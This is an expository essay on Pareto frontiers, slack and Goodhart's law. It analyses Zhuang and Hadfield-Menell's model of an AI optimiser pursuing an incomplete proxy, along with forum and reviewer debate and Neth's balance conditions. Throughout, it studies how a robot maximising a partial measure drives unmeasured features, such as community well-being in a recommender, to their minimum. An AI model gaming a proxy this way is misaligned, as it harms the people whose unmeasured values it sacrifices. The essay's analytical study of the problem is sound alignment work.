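# Pareto Frontiers, Positive-Sum Improvements and the Sacrifice of Unmeasured Values

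## The dispute and the terms it uses

A Pareto frontier is the set of attainable states from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and sociologist who proposed a cautious way of comparing outcomes. *Evaluating outcomes*, a unit of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, explains that one outcome improves on another only if at least one person prefers it and nobody is worse off. The same comparison works for the different things that a person or society values, such as health, leisure and clean air. Either can gain more of all of these until it reaches the frontier, where more of one means less of another.

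The frontier matters to an old problem, which is that people often steer by a measure that captures only part of what they want. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of caring about education but measuring test scores. Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Designers of artificial intelligence face the same difficulty, because they have to give the system a goal and cannot write down everything they value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimiser that pursues an incomplete goal with limited resources. It concludes that, under certain conditions, pursuing any such goal for long enough leaves people arbitrarily worse off.

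### An objection and a reply

One objection to this model appeared in the comments on a forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, in which Thomas (2023) asked how hard one should push on a flawed measurement. A commenter offered Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as related work and took it to have two main assumptions: that we want more of every feature the model counts, and that any increase in a feature uses up part of a limited budget. Given the budget assumption, the commenter thought it obvious that an optimiser given only some of the features would ruin the others. The commenter also thought the result might mislead, because the assumption seemed to rule out mutually beneficial changes.

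A second commenter defended the budget assumption as true almost everywhere, because improving anything takes resources and even an irreversible computation requires some minimum amount of them. This commenter thought any weakness in the model lay in the assumption that more of every feature is always better.

The critic replied with an example. Someone who owns a bed sleeps on the floor every night for no particular reason and spends the days tired and miserable. If this person starts using the bed, nothing worth mentioning gets worse. Besides efficiency gains like this one, the critic cited mutually beneficial deals, such as helping two sides negotiate to avoid a war. The critic granted that one can always look for a hidden downside (the bed wears out sooner, the decision takes some thought), but doubted that readers of the paper have such downsides in mind.

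The second commenter then realised that they had been defending a different assumption. They wished the discussion had separated the assumption that every gain uses up some resource from the assumption that every gain does damage somewhere else. This partial agreement leaves open which assumption the model contains and whether what happens to the neglected features depends on it.

### A picture with two features

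Neth restates the model in a form simple enough to draw. Two things, called *features*, contribute to how good the world is, happiness and beauty. A pair of numbers, happiness first, describes a state of the world. *True utility* measures how good a state is, counting every feature. Here it is the sum of the two numbers.

Resources are limited, so some pairs can't be achieved. A state with happiness x and beauty y uses 2^x + 2^y units of resources, and 20 units are available. The *cost function* C = 2^x + 2^y − 20 expresses this limit, and a state is feasible only if C is at most zero. Each feature also has a *lower bound*, the lowest value it can take, which is zero here. The *feasible set* contains all the states that meet these conditions.

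| Happiness | Beauty | Resources used (of 20) | True utility | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | inside the frontier |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 | inside the frontier |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 | on the frontier |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 20 | 6.64 | on the frontier; the best feasible state |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 | on the frontier |

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person or feature better off and none worse off, such as going from (2, 2) to (3, 3). The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible states where no such change is possible. In the picture, it is the arc of states that use all 20 units. *Slack* is the gap between the present state and the frontier. At (2, 2), the slack is 12 unspent units. Slack can also remain after money is spent, as with the sleeper on the floor, who has already paid for the bed but isn't using it.

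*Opportunity cost* is what one gives up by not putting a resource to its best alternative use, and it explains much of the confusion in the exchange. Suppose that happiness rises from 2 to 3 while beauty stays at 2, using 4 of the 12 spare units. Those 4 units could instead have raised beauty from 2 to 3, so the extra happiness has an opportunity cost of one unit of beauty. This is a missed gain, since there is as much beauty as before. At (4, 2), where happiness is 4, beauty is 2 and no units are spare, the same phrase describes an actual loss, because raising happiness further means reducing the beauty that already exists.

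Being on the frontier does not make an outcome good. CORE Econ points out that a very unequal distribution of food is on the frontier as long as every scrap is eaten by someone who enjoys it even a little, since feeding the hungry would mean taking food from someone else. In the picture, (4.25, 0) is on the frontier and (3, 3) is not, but (3, 3) has much higher true utility.

### Two senses of "positive-sum"

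The commenters also used "positive-sum" in different senses, without remarking on it. The critic meant a change that improves some things without hurting others. The second commenter wrote that trade can be positive-sum if its cost is low enough and the gain in utility large enough. In this second sense, somebody may be worse off even though the total rises.

By definition, no change from a frontier state can benefit everyone, but a change can still raise the total. Moving along the arc from (4, 2) to (3.32, 3.32) gives up 0.68 of happiness for 1.32 of beauty, which raises true utility from 6 to 6.64. The total rises because, at (4, 2), a small cut in happiness frees enough resources for about four times as much beauty. Being on the frontier is therefore a poor argument for staying at the same point.

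Whether a higher total is enough to justify the move depends on what the axes represent. If they represent happiness and beauty, which both matter to one person, and true utility already reflects how that person weighs them, the move is better. But if they represent the well-being of two people, the move leaves one of them worse off.

In an example from CORE Econ, two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between integrated pest control and a chemical called Toxic Tide. If both use the chemical, they get 2 each, and if both avoid it, they get 3 each. If only one uses it, that farmer gets 4 and the other gets 1. Three of the four outcomes are Pareto efficient, meaning they are on the frontier. The exception is (2, 2), since both farmers prefer (3, 3). The efficient outcomes don't all have the same total, since (3, 3) adds up to 6 and the other two add up to 5.

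When the outcome moves from (1, 4), where only Bala uses the chemical, to (3, 3), Anil gains 2 and Bala loses 1. Economists call this a *Kaldor-Hicks improvement*, a change whose winners could compensate its losers and still gain, whether or not they actually pay. If the payoffs are money, Anil could give Bala 1.5, leaving Anil with 1.5 and Bala with 4.5, which is more than each had at the start.

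If Anil can actually make that payment, then (1.5, 4.5) is feasible and (1, 4) was never on the frontier. If he can't, Bala loses. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement from a state that is truly on the frontier therefore always leaves someone worse off, whatever the winners could pay on paper. This also means that we have to specify which payments and agreements are possible before we can locate the frontier.

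Totals also need a common scale, so anyone who argues from them has to defend the weight given to each player's payoffs. Game theorists can stretch or shift one player's payoffs without changing what that player prefers. For this reason, *zero sum is a misnomer*, a forum post on the vocabulary of game theory, takes "zero-sum" in most formal contexts to mean that the players' interests are opposed, with one player's payoff falling in a straight line as the other's rises, whether or not the payoffs add up to zero. If all of Bala's payoffs are multiplied by three, Anil and Bala's move from (1, 4) to (3, 3) becomes a move from (1, 12) to (3, 9), and the total falls from 13 to 12 instead of rising from 5 to 6. The move from (2, 2) to (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement, a gain for both farmers on any scale, so the argument for it needs no weights.

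### Three claims

With the terms in place, the argument over the model comes down to three claims that are easy to run together:

- Every gain uses resources.
- No gain is possible without a loss.
- Maximising a partial measure sacrifices whatever the measure leaves out.

Even if every gain uses resources, it doesn't follow that every gain brings a loss. Neth's picture proves this. Throughout the feasible set, more happiness uses more resources, and so does more beauty. Yet at (2, 2), happiness can rise to 3 or 4 without reducing beauty. The conclusion that every gain brings a loss needs the further premise that there is no slack, meaning that all the resources are in use and none is being wasted. Whether there is slack depends on the situation and can change over time. In a job negotiation, the two sides often begin by finding terms that suit them both and end with the salary, where one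 side's gain is the other's loss.

Everyone can gain from a fixed stock of resources even after all of it has been handed out. *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto*, an essay on cooperation, gives the example of a family sharing a cake. The children want more icing and the parent wants more chocolate cake. If they start with equal slices and swap, each gets more of what they like, although the amount of cake stays the same. The division is zero-sum by weight, but the equal slices left slack in how much the family could enjoy the cake.

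The claim about partial measures is harder to judge. Suppose nobody can measure beauty, so an optimiser maximises happiness alone. Happiness is now a *proxy*, a measure that counts only some of the features and that someone maximises in place of true utility. Beauty is an *unmeasured feature*, one that matters to true utility but is absent from the proxy. From (2, 2) the optimiser might use up the slack first, which takes happiness to 4, leaves beauty at 2 and raises true utility from 4 to 6. After that, happiness can rise only if beauty falls, and each equal gain in happiness takes more beauty than the one before. The last quarter of a unit of happiness takes all the remaining beauty. The optimiser stops at (4.25, 0), because beauty can fall no lower.

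In this example, slack delays the loss of beauty but does not prevent it. This is a problem for the critic in the comments, because the existence of mutual gains today does not show that an optimiser will leave the unmeasured features alone once it has taken those gains. But the example does not prove that maximising the proxy does harm. If the optimiser starts at (2, 2), true utility rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. If it starts at (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to the same 4.25. "Sacrifices the rest" can mean that the unmeasured features fall to their minimum or that the world as a whole gets worse, and the same end state can fit the first meaning without fitting the second.

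Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if the optimiser settles at some state, every unmeasured feature is at its lower bound there, but they comment that this is "not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". As Neth sets out the argument, it needs a second premise, that it is bad for all the unmeasured features to be at their minimum. *The reverse Goodhart problem*, another forum post, makes a similar distinction. It is a tautology that maximising a proxy cannot serve the true goal better than maximising the true goal would, and the gap between 4.25 and 6.64 in the picture illustrates this. The further claim that true utility will at some point begin to fall need not hold for every pairing of a proxy with a true goal.

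It does hold in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a system that recommends content to users. Four features matter: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. True utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting value, as it eventually does whichever two features they choose. In that example, as in Neth's picture, the features compete for a common budget throughout. This makes them *substitutes*, meaning that more of one makes the others harder to produce, but features can also be *complements*, where more of one makes another easier to produce. An optimiser that needed beauty to produce happiness would have a reason to keep some beauty.

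## What the resource model assumes about cost

The commenters disagreed about what the cost function C rules out, which depends on how the model defines and uses C. The model has two actors, a human and a robot, which are Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms for any designer and any AI system. The human cares about the state of the world but can change it only through the robot. The robot's only connection to what the human cares about is the goal the human gives it.

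### Features, limits and the robot's path

The world's initial state can be any feasible state. The cost function C, which is at most zero in every feasible state, must meet two conditions. It must be *continuous*, which means that a small enough change in the features changes C only slightly. It must also be *strictly increasing* in each feature, which means that C rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. In the picture with happiness and beauty, C is 2^x + 2^y − 20, which meets both conditions. Neth calls C a cost function, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it a "constraint function".

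True utility is also continuous and strictly increasing, so more of any feature is better if nothing else changes. The proxy can give the features it includes different weights than true utility does, but the theorem below requires it to be continuous and strictly increasing in each of them.

The robot then moves the world along a path, which the paper calls an *optimisation sequence*. A rate function f gives how fast each feature rises or falls at each moment. The state at time t is the initial state plus the total change so far, which is the integral of f from 0 to t. The path has to stay inside the feasible set. In the long run, the proxy also has to approach the highest value any feasible state allows, or grow without limit if it has no upper bound.

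Nothing else restricts the path. A robot maximising happiness from (2, 2) could use up the slack first, as the optimiser in the earlier example did, and true utility would climb to 6 along the way. It could also eliminate beauty first, passing through (2, 0), and then raise happiness, in which case true utility would drop to 2 along the way. Both paths end at (4.25, 0).

### Why unmeasured features end at their minimum

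By Theorem 1 in the paper, every unmeasured feature ends at its lower bound if the state settles down. The proof shows exactly what the model needs to assume about cost.

The proxy approaches its highest feasible value, so once the state has settled, no other feasible state has a higher proxy value. Suppose that beauty, which the proxy doesn't count, is still above its lower bound at this end state. Lowering beauty slightly leaves the proxy unchanged but reduces C, because C is strictly increasing in beauty. C is now below zero, even if it was exactly zero before. Because C is continuous, we can then raise happiness by a small enough amount to keep C at or below zero. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than the end state, because the proxy is strictly increasing in happiness. This is a contradiction, so beauty must be at its lower bound at the end state.

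In the state (4, 2), happiness uses 16 units of resources and beauty uses 4, which is the whole budget of 20. Cutting beauty from 2 to 1 frees 2 units, which can raise happiness from 4 to about 4.17. The robot can repeat this kind of exchange until no beauty is left.

The theorem requires C to be strictly increasing, so that lowering beauty frees resources. If beauty took no resources, so that C was simply 2^x − 20, lowering it would free nothing. The robot could then reach the highest possible happiness with beauty still at 2, and the theorem would fail.

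Continuity also matters, because it lets the robot turn even small savings into a higher proxy score. If happiness came only in whole units, going from 4 to 5 would take 16 more units of resources, but giving up all the beauty at (4, 2) would free only 3, so the robot could leave beauty where it was.

Theorem 1 doesn't depend on the assumption that more of every feature is better for the human, which the second commenter may well have been right to doubt. Neth points out that the proxy has to be strictly increasing in the features it counts, but true utility doesn't.

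The proof also makes no assumption about slack in the initial state, so it holds even if most of the world's resources start idle. If some were still idle at the end, the robot could use them to raise happiness without touching beauty, and the state wouldn't have settled. The theorem therefore doesn't have to assume that the final state has no slack, because this follows from maximising the proxy.

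The theorem does not cover paths that never settle. If beauty had no lower bound and giving up each unit of it produced another unit of happiness, the robot could keep trading forever. Another theorem in the paper covers such cases and concerns how low true utility can go.

### Where every feature can gain

The critic who commented on Thomas's post accepted that there are no free gains on the Pareto frontier, but objected that the budget assumption went further and made positive-sum interactions "literally never possible". Under the definitions above, this is a claim about C that we can check.

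If C is below zero at some state, we can raise every feature slightly and still keep C at or below zero, because C is continuous. The new state is feasible and has more of every feature, so it is a Pareto improvement. For example, moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) raises C from −12 to −4.

When C is exactly zero, raising one or more features without lowering any pushes C above zero, because C is strictly increasing in each feature. The new state isn't feasible, so no feature can rise unless another falls.

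In this model, the Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states where C equals zero. Pareto improvements exist everywhere else in the feasible set, so the critic's charge is false as a claim about the mathematics.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell must have had states with slack in mind, because parts of their paper would make no sense without them. They consider a worst-case robot that sharply reduces an unmeasured feature for a tiny gain in a measured one. In the picture, such a robot might move from (4, 2) to (4.01, 0), which leaves 2.89 units of resources idle. Beauty could then return to about 1.96 without any loss of happiness, so almost all of the lost beauty was unnecessary.

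To set such cases aside, they consider an *efficient* robot, one that does not destroy resources. Their definition rules out a state if the robot could do at least as well on the proxy while changing some feature less and no feature more. Starting from (2, 2), an efficient robot must leave beauty unchanged until happiness reaches 4, because until then it can make Pareto improvements that raise happiness without affecting beauty. If C were zero in every feasible state, there would be no such improvements to make and no idle resources for a wasteful robot to leave behind.

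Some of the paper's wording makes the critic's reading understandable. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduce C, they write that it forces an agent to make trade-offs between features, without adding that this applies only once the slack is gone. Later, they say more carefully that trying to increase features without decreasing others "eventually hits the feasibility constraint".

### The sleeper and the meaning of cost

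The critic's example of a person who owns a bed but sleeps on the floor still seems hard to fit into the model. Getting into the bed makes this person better rested and takes practically no resources, yet in the model the cost C has to rise whenever a feature rises.

The model can fit the example without a search for a hidden downside, depending on what C measures. If C measures the resources people actually use up, the critic is right. The sleeper has already paid for the bed, so moving into it increases rest without using up more resources, which is inconsistent with a strictly increasing C.

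But suppose C measures the least anyone would need to bring about a state. Being tired and miserable takes less than being well rested, because anyone can sleep badly on a floor without owning a bed. C is therefore lower for the night on the floor than for the night in the bed, as the model requires. Both states are feasible for a person who owns a bed, and if they sleep on the floor, the unused bed is slack.

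The definition of C fits the idea of a minimum requirement better. C depends only on the levels of the features, so it has the same value whether people reached those levels efficiently or wastefully. In the definition of the feasible set, only the sign of C matters, because it separates the states that can exist from those that can't. Doubling every value of C would leave the same states feasible.

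Still, a reader could easily come away with the other idea. Soon after the model appeared, the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly publication that summarises research on AI alignment, described it as one in which a fixed, finite resource, which one could think of as money, can be used to raise each feature from its minimum. Thinking of the resource as money suggests that cost is the amount spent, which is the same whether a person sleeps in the bed they bought or on the floor next to it.

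The summary also includes the informal argument that gaining more resources "often requires sacrifices" in some features. In the model itself, the robot never gains resources, because the limit is fixed. It can use idle resources, which requires no sacrifice, or free resources that other features are using, which does. Once no resources are idle, only the second option remains.

### Slack in the recommender system

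The paper's example, a content recommendation system, has room for gains of this kind. True utility is the sum of the system's four features. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents the limits on the user's attention and screen space. In the example, the system starts with a chronological or random ranking, where diversity and well-being are high.

The table shows some states that this limit allows. Each state lists revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, in that order. The numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that no feature can fall below zero.

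| State | Sum of squares (at most 100) | True utility | Can any feature rise without another falling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 5, 5) | 52 | 12 | yes, all four can |
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 80 | 16 | yes, all four can |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100 | 20 | no |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 100 | 16 | no |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 100 | 14.14 | no |

From (1, 1, 5, 5), all four features can rise by 1 to reach (2, 2, 6, 6) without using up the budget. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the budget is used up. Raising revenue from 7 to 7.1 would take 1.41 units, and cutting community well-being from 1 to 0 would free only 1, so the robot would have to reduce diversity or engagement as well.

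Suppose the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. From (1, 1, 5, 5), moving to (2, 2, 6, 6) earns the robot the same proxy score as moving to (2, 2, 5, 5), because the proxy leaves out diversity and well-being. But the robot can reach (5, 5, 5, 5) without reducing either of them. This is a Pareto improvement on the starting state and also the best state, with a true utility of 20. Over this stretch, a robot with the incomplete goal does as well as one with the full goal.

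The proxy is 10 at this point, but the robot can continue to (7, 7, 1, 1), where the proxy is 14, and then to the last state in the table, where it is about 14.14. That final gain of 0.14 requires giving up all the remaining diversity and well-being. The slack at the start does not affect this end state, which Theorem 1 describes.

In this case true utility ends above its starting value of 12, whereas in the paper's plot it ends below the start. Starting with more diversity and well-being gives the paper's result. At (1, 1, 6.5, 6.5), true utility is 15 and the squares add up to 86.5, so all four features can still rise together, but true utility ends at 14.14. The human can therefore prefer the initial state to the final one even when the initial state has slack.

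The assumption that features can't fall below zero is necessary here. The square of a negative number gets smaller as the number rises towards zero, so this C is strictly increasing only for values of zero or more. At (8, 0, 0, −6), for example, community well-being is −6 and the squares add up to 100. Raising well-being to 0 lowers the sum to 64, which frees up resources without making any other feature worse.

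If features can take negative values, the formula allows one feature to be raised without lowering another even at the limit of the budget, which a strictly increasing C rules out. Theorem 1 also fails. If well-being could go as low as −10, a robot maximising revenue and engagement would stop lowering it at zero, because lowering it further would use up resources instead of freeing them. Well-being, the unmeasured feature, would settle 10 points above its lower bound. Neth's version avoids this problem because 2^x increases with x for both negative and positive values.

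### What the model leaves out

The critic was wrong about what the model permits but had a point about what it helps us understand. The model takes the initial state as given, so it doesn't explain why slack exists or how much of it there is. A person might sleep on the floor out of habit, and two countries might go to war because neither trusts the other, but in the model both are just feasible states where C is below zero. The robot can move straight from war to peace without anyone's agreement.

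If the world is far from the frontier, a robot with an incomplete goal could do good for a long time before it had to take anything from the unmeasured features, but near the frontier the trade-offs begin almost at once. We would need to know C to tell how close the frontier is. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper raised this difficulty about the remedies it proposes, noting that C describes how features trade off and seems hard to learn in a complex environment.

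The model also keeps C fixed over time. One of the critic's examples of an efficiency gain was switching to a more efficient design. The model can represent this gain as slack if the design already exists and people have failed to adopt it. But if someone still has to invent the design, the gain changes which states are feasible, which a fixed C can't represent.

Suppose an invention makes resources go further, so that the budget in the picture with happiness and beauty is effectively 32 units instead of 20. The state (4, 2) was on the old frontier, but now beauty can rise from 2 to 4 with no loss of happiness. The original model allowed no such mutual gain from that state. The larger budget doesn't protect beauty, though. A robot that maximises happiness ends at about (4.95, 0) under the new limit, for the same reason that it ended at (4.25, 0) under the old one.

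An endless run of inventions would be a harder case, because the state might never settle and Theorem 1 applies only to states that do. But at every stage beauty would still be using resources that could go towards happiness, so the exchange in the proof would still raise the proxy. Reducing the resources that both features need wouldn't protect beauty unless the inventions also changed the relationship between the two, so that cutting beauty no longer made room for more happiness.

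One could instead define the feasible set to include everything that any future invention will make possible. C would then stay fixed, and almost every state the world has ever been in would be far inside the frontier. But the model's requirement on the robot would become much stronger. In the long run the robot's proxy has to approach the highest value that any feasible state allows, so the robot would have to make or acquire all the relevant inventions itself.

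### Reviewers on the monotonicity assumptions

The critic also called the result unsurprising. The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had made similar remarks, though they traced the result to a different assumption. One wrote that the various assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and that the paper didn't discuss the intuition behind them. The reviewer thought a cursory reader could easily infer that more was going on than really was.

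The same reviewer put Theorem 1 into plain words. If moving in one direction always makes more utility available from moving in other directions, an optimal agent will move in that direction until it can go no further. Here the direction is toward less beauty, and the utility is the proxy's. Stated this way, the theorem is close to obvious, and it clearly depends on the assumption that giving up beauty *always* makes room for more happiness, not on scarcity at the starting point. That assumption might be false in a world where happiness depended on beauty.

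The reviewer first scored the paper somewhat below the bar for acceptance and suggested a simpler version with a linear utility function, a convex feasible region and a picture for each theorem. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The reviewer raised the score to 7 after the authors said they planned to make utility linear and C convex. In the published paper, the recommender example has this form, but the general model still allows any continuous, strictly increasing functions. The meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explains why the paper was accepted and also records a concern that its conditions and results were not very transparent. The meta-reviewer thought this could be fixed and saw value in formalising "accepted lore".

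Another reviewer called it unjustified to assume that true utility strictly increases in every feature. This is a reasonable complaint about human values, since people can have too much of many things they like. Theorem 1 doesn't depend on the assumption, because its proof relies on the proxy and C. But the assumption does affect how we should judge the outcome. If more of a feature is always better, then driving it to its lower bound is always a loss in itself, and the question is whether the gains in the measured features make up for it. If people had too much of the feature to begin with, some of the reduction would be an improvement, even though the robot made it for unrelated reasons.

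## When maximising a partial measure lowers true utility

A robot that drives beauty to its minimum also raises happiness, so the world may still end up better than it began. Neth sets out the case against proxies in three steps:

1. Maximising the proxy takes every unmeasured feature to its minimum.
2. It is bad for every unmeasured feature to be at its minimum.
3. Maximising the proxy is therefore bad.

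Theorem 1 establishes step 1 for any path that settles, but step 2 needs a separate argument. Neth gives the example of a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. At first, aiming for more papers improves the research. But time is limited, and the staff end up publishing many variations on the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Step 2 seems right in this case because originality and significance matter so much to research that no number of papers could make up for losing them.

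In other cases step 2 is false. In a variant of the picture with happiness and beauty, adapted from one of Neth's examples, beauty takes eight times as many resources as before and happiness counts double. A state is feasible if 2^x + 8 × 2^y is at most 20, and true utility is 2x + y. The best feasible state is (3.58, 0), which is worth 7.17. A robot that maximises happiness ends at this state, with beauty at its minimum, as Theorem 1 requires.

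### Theorem 2 and the lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when true utility is bound to end up very low. For any number u, they call a problem *u-costly* if true utility ends at or below u on every path that takes the proxy to its highest feasible value. (If the proxy only comes close to that value from time to time, true utility only has to dip to u from time to time.)

Their Theorem 2 requires that, for every u, the set of states where C is at most zero and true utility is at least u is *compact*. A compact set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or undesirable. The condition doesn't include the lower bounds, so it also covers states with less beauty than the world allows.

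The original picture meets this condition. Happiness can't exceed 4.32, because 2^4.32 is already 20. A state with very little beauty therefore can't be worth much. Any state within the budget that is worth at least 4 has beauty of at least −0.26.

Theorem 2 applies to proxies that are continuous and strictly increasing, as in Theorem 1. According to the theorem, the condition holds if and only if, for every such incomplete proxy, maximising it can be made to reduce true utility by any chosen amount by lowering the lower bound of any one feature it omits.

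The picture shows why the condition leads to harm. Among the states worth at least 4, the one with the most happiness, which compactness guarantees exists, is (4.26, −0.26). If beauty can fall below −0.26, the robot can free more resources and push happiness past 4.26. Every state with that much happiness is worth less than 4, and the robot must end up in one of them because it maximises happiness. The same reasoning works for any other utility threshold. To push true utility below −10, for example, beauty has to be able to fall below about −14.3.

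The result therefore depends on how low beauty can go. The robot's final state is worth 4.25 if the lower bound is 0, 3.29 if it is −1, 2.30 if it is −2, and −5.68 if it is −10. When the bound drops from −1 to −2, the robot gives up one unit of beauty for about 0.02 more happiness.

A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper summarised the theorem as showing roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad area. This condition is easy to miss in the paper's introduction, which describes optimisation from any initial state as eventually leaving people arbitrarily worse off. The discussion after the proof, however, lists a sufficiently low lower bound as a separate requirement.

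The paper also attributes the losses in its recommender example to Theorem 2, but the example doesn't fit the theorem well. Negative values use up the budget there too, so true utility ends at 14.14 however far below zero the lower bounds are.

### When the condition holds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give three requirements that together guarantee compactness:

- As a feature grows, the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it never rises, and it tends towards zero.
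- True utility and cost are both *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of terms and each term depends on one feature only.
- Raising any feature by one unit always takes at least some fixed minimum of resources.

The first of these is a form of diminishing returns. Trading beauty for happiness may be worthwhile at first, but the trade gets worse as happiness grows and eventually does harm.

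The Alignment Newsletter explains that separability means neither what it takes to raise a feature nor what people gain from raising it depends on the levels of the other features. One NeurIPS reviewer called this "an incredibly strong assumption" and complained that the draft hid it by mentioning only its consequences, but the published paper states it openly.

These requirements are sufficient but not necessary. The picture fails the third, because raising beauty by a unit takes almost no resources when beauty is far below zero. But the set of states worth at least u is compact, so Theorem 2 still applies.

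### Too weak and too strong

One of Neth's two objections to using compactness to explain why proxies fail is that the condition is too weak. It holds in the picture, yet a robot that starts at (2, 2) and maximises happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. The robot stops before it does any harm because beauty cannot fall below zero. Compactness implies only that there would be harm if beauty could fall far enough.

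The other objection is that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that has a lower bound. Suppose no state has a utility below −100. Then the set of states with utility of at least −100 includes every state that meets the resource limit. This set is unbounded, because lowering a feature never breaks the limit, so it isn't compact.

But a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all the states in the same order. The best feasible state is still (3.32, 3.32), and a robot maximising happiness still ends at (4.25, 0). If it starts at (3, 3), true utility falls from 0.998 to 0.986. The drop is smaller than with x + y, but people who rank the states this way would still prefer the starting point.

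Theorem 2 rightly excludes cases where true utility has a floor, because utility can't become arbitrarily low in them. But we usually want to know whether the outcome is worse than what we have or could have had, and it can be worse even if the possible loss is limited. Neth adds that unbounded utilities also cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that are closer to this question. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum. The picture satisfies it, since beauty is 3.32 in the best state. With Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy never reaches the best feasible state. The condition fails in the variant where beauty takes more resources, and the robot then reaches the best state.

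Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over fixed resources, where the proxy represents only some of them. A good bargain for the whole group would be unlikely to leave all the unrepresented people with nothing.

A robot can miss the best state and still improve on the starting one, as it does from (2, 2). *Actual Balance* is a stronger condition that rules out such an improvement. It holds if some unmeasured feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The condition holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Combined with Theorem 1, Actual Balance implies that true utility ends lower than it began.

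Actual Balance holds when the starting state is already better than any possible state without the neglected feature. Despite its name, it doesn't require the features to be at similar levels. It holds at (4, 1), which has a utility of 5, but fails at (2, 2), even though the features are equal there.

Both conditions require less information about true utility than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires knowing only which states are best, and Actual Balance requires knowing only how states rank against the starting point. Compactness can hold for x + y and fail for another function that puts the states in the same order, so it depends on more than which outcomes people prefer.

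Actual Balance also misses some cases of harm. In the recommender example, a start of (1, 1, 6.5, 6.5) has a true utility of 15. The best state with well-being at zero, (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), has a true utility of 17.32, as does the best state with diversity at zero, so Actual Balance fails. Yet a robot maximising revenue and engagement lowers true utility from 15 to 14.14, because it eliminates both diversity and well-being. A weaker condition covers this case by requiring only that the start be better than every feasible state with *all* the unmeasured features at their minimum. This is enough to ensure harm because, by Theorem 1, the robot drives all of them to their minimum.

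Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and there is often some reason for the way things are. This will be truer in some places than in others. For example, a department that publishes important work has a lot to lose from counting papers, while one that publishes almost nothing might gain from it, even in the long run.

### Slack does not settle the matter

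Pareto improvements are possible from both (2, 2) and (3, 3), but maximising happiness raises true utility from one and lowers it from the other. The table adds two starting points on the frontier.

| Start | Unused units | True utility at start | True utility at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 12 | 4 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (4, 2) | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (2, 1), in the variant with costlier beauty | 0 | 5 | 7.17 |

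Both harm and improvement can occur with or without slack. In the last row, the robot improves the world by giving up all the beauty, because beauty took a lot of resources and happiness counted double.

Maximising the proxy can lower true utility even when there is a lot of slack. If happiness and beauty start out equal in the original picture, true utility ends lower whenever both start above about 2.12. A state at that level uses less than 9 of the 20 units, so more than half the budget is unused and every feature could still rise.

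### How much a proxy loses

Neth also defines two measures of how much harm a proxy does. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. In the picture it is about 2.40, calculated from the unrounded values of 6.64 and 4.25. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. From (3, 3) it is 1.75, and from (2, 2) it is −0.25, which is a gain.

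Ideal loss is useful for deciding whether to replace the proxy. Suppose that finding out how to measure beauty and pursuing true utility directly would use up 1 unit of true utility. That would leave 5.64, more than the proxy's 4.25. If it used up 3 units, only 3.64 would be left, and the proxy would be better. In general, Neth concludes, true utility is worth pursuing over the proxy if doing so uses up no more than the ideal loss.

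This rule leaves out the option of doing nothing. From (3, 3), using 1 unit to pursue true utility gives 5.64, which is better than pursuing the proxy but worse than the 6 that people already had. Pursuing true utility is worthwhile only if it uses less than 0.64 units. From (2, 2), where doing nothing gives 4, it beats both alternatives even if it uses up to 2.40 units.

### Wants and goals that can be satisfied

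One commenter on Thomas's post blamed the assumption that more is always better. The commenter suggested that this assumption might fail for goods whose utility grows more slowly than a logarithm, but worried that people might always want more status, at least relative to others.

Slow growth doesn't violate the assumption, because growth can keep slowing without ever stopping. Diminishing returns of this kind are also among the conditions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use to prove that harm is guaranteed.

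Dropping the assumption doesn't make the proxy safe either. Suppose people want exactly 2 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, and true utility falls by 1 for every unit that either feature is above or below that level. True utility is highest at (2, 2), where it is 0. A robot that maximises happiness still moves to (4.25, 0), where true utility is −4.25. Under the original true utility, x + y, the same move was a slight improvement.

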